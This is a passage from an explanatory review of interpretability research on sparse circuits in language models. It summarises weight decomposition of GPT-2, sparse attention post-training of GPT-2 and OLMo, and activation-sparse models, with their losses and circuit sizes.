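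Another approach is to rewrite a model's weights instead of deleting them. Suppose 100 inputs each connect to the same 100 outputs with a weight of 1. Removing any of the 10,000 connections changes the result. But adding a unit that sums the inputs and passes the total to every output gives exactly the same result with 200 connections. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly approximates each weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices.

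They did this for all 48 attention and hidden-layer matrices in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and then retrained the remaining weights. The rewritten model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they trained with sparse weights from the start. It used 20.6 million tokens of text, not counting the text originally used to train GPT-2, while the sparse-trained model used 2.9 billion. The two models' circuits were similar in size on two of four tasks. On the other two, ablating the sparse-trained model's circuit did almost no harm or even helped, so that circuit wasn't necessary. The rewritten model's circuits passed this test on all four tasks.

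This result is only weak evidence against sparse training. The sparse-trained model kept about a third of its weights, far more than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, and the inventors of the rival method trained it. The result does suggest that an existing model can yield small circuits if the method can create new units, which pruning never does.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, removed links between tokens rather than weights. An ordinary attention layer lets each token draw on all the earlier ones. The researchers retrained existing models to use as few of these links as possible while keeping the loss below a limit. They used a penalty whose strength adjusted automatically during training, as in Weigend and colleagues' method.

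GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo, a model with 7 billion weights, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits in the retrained models needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. OLMo is the largest model in any of these experiments whose circuits became simpler throughout the network with so small a drop in accuracy. But the method shows only where information travels, and the hidden layers that process it are as dense as before.

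Korznikov and colleagues restricted the activations instead, allowing only eight of the 8,192 units in each hidden layer of their story-writing model to be active for any one token. They tested readability by having a language model describe a unit and then use the description to predict when the unit would be active. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for this model and 60.5% of the time for a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

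Their circuits were also small. In a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something, 11 units were enough to give the word "eat" at least 95% of its original probability. One of them responded to hunger, and forcing its activation to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely. In 14 of 15 other examples, 50 units or fewer were enough, and the median was 12. The weights were not sparse, so each unit took input from all 256 channels. A reader can see which few units were responsible for a particular word, but has to follow hundreds of weights to work out why each one became active.
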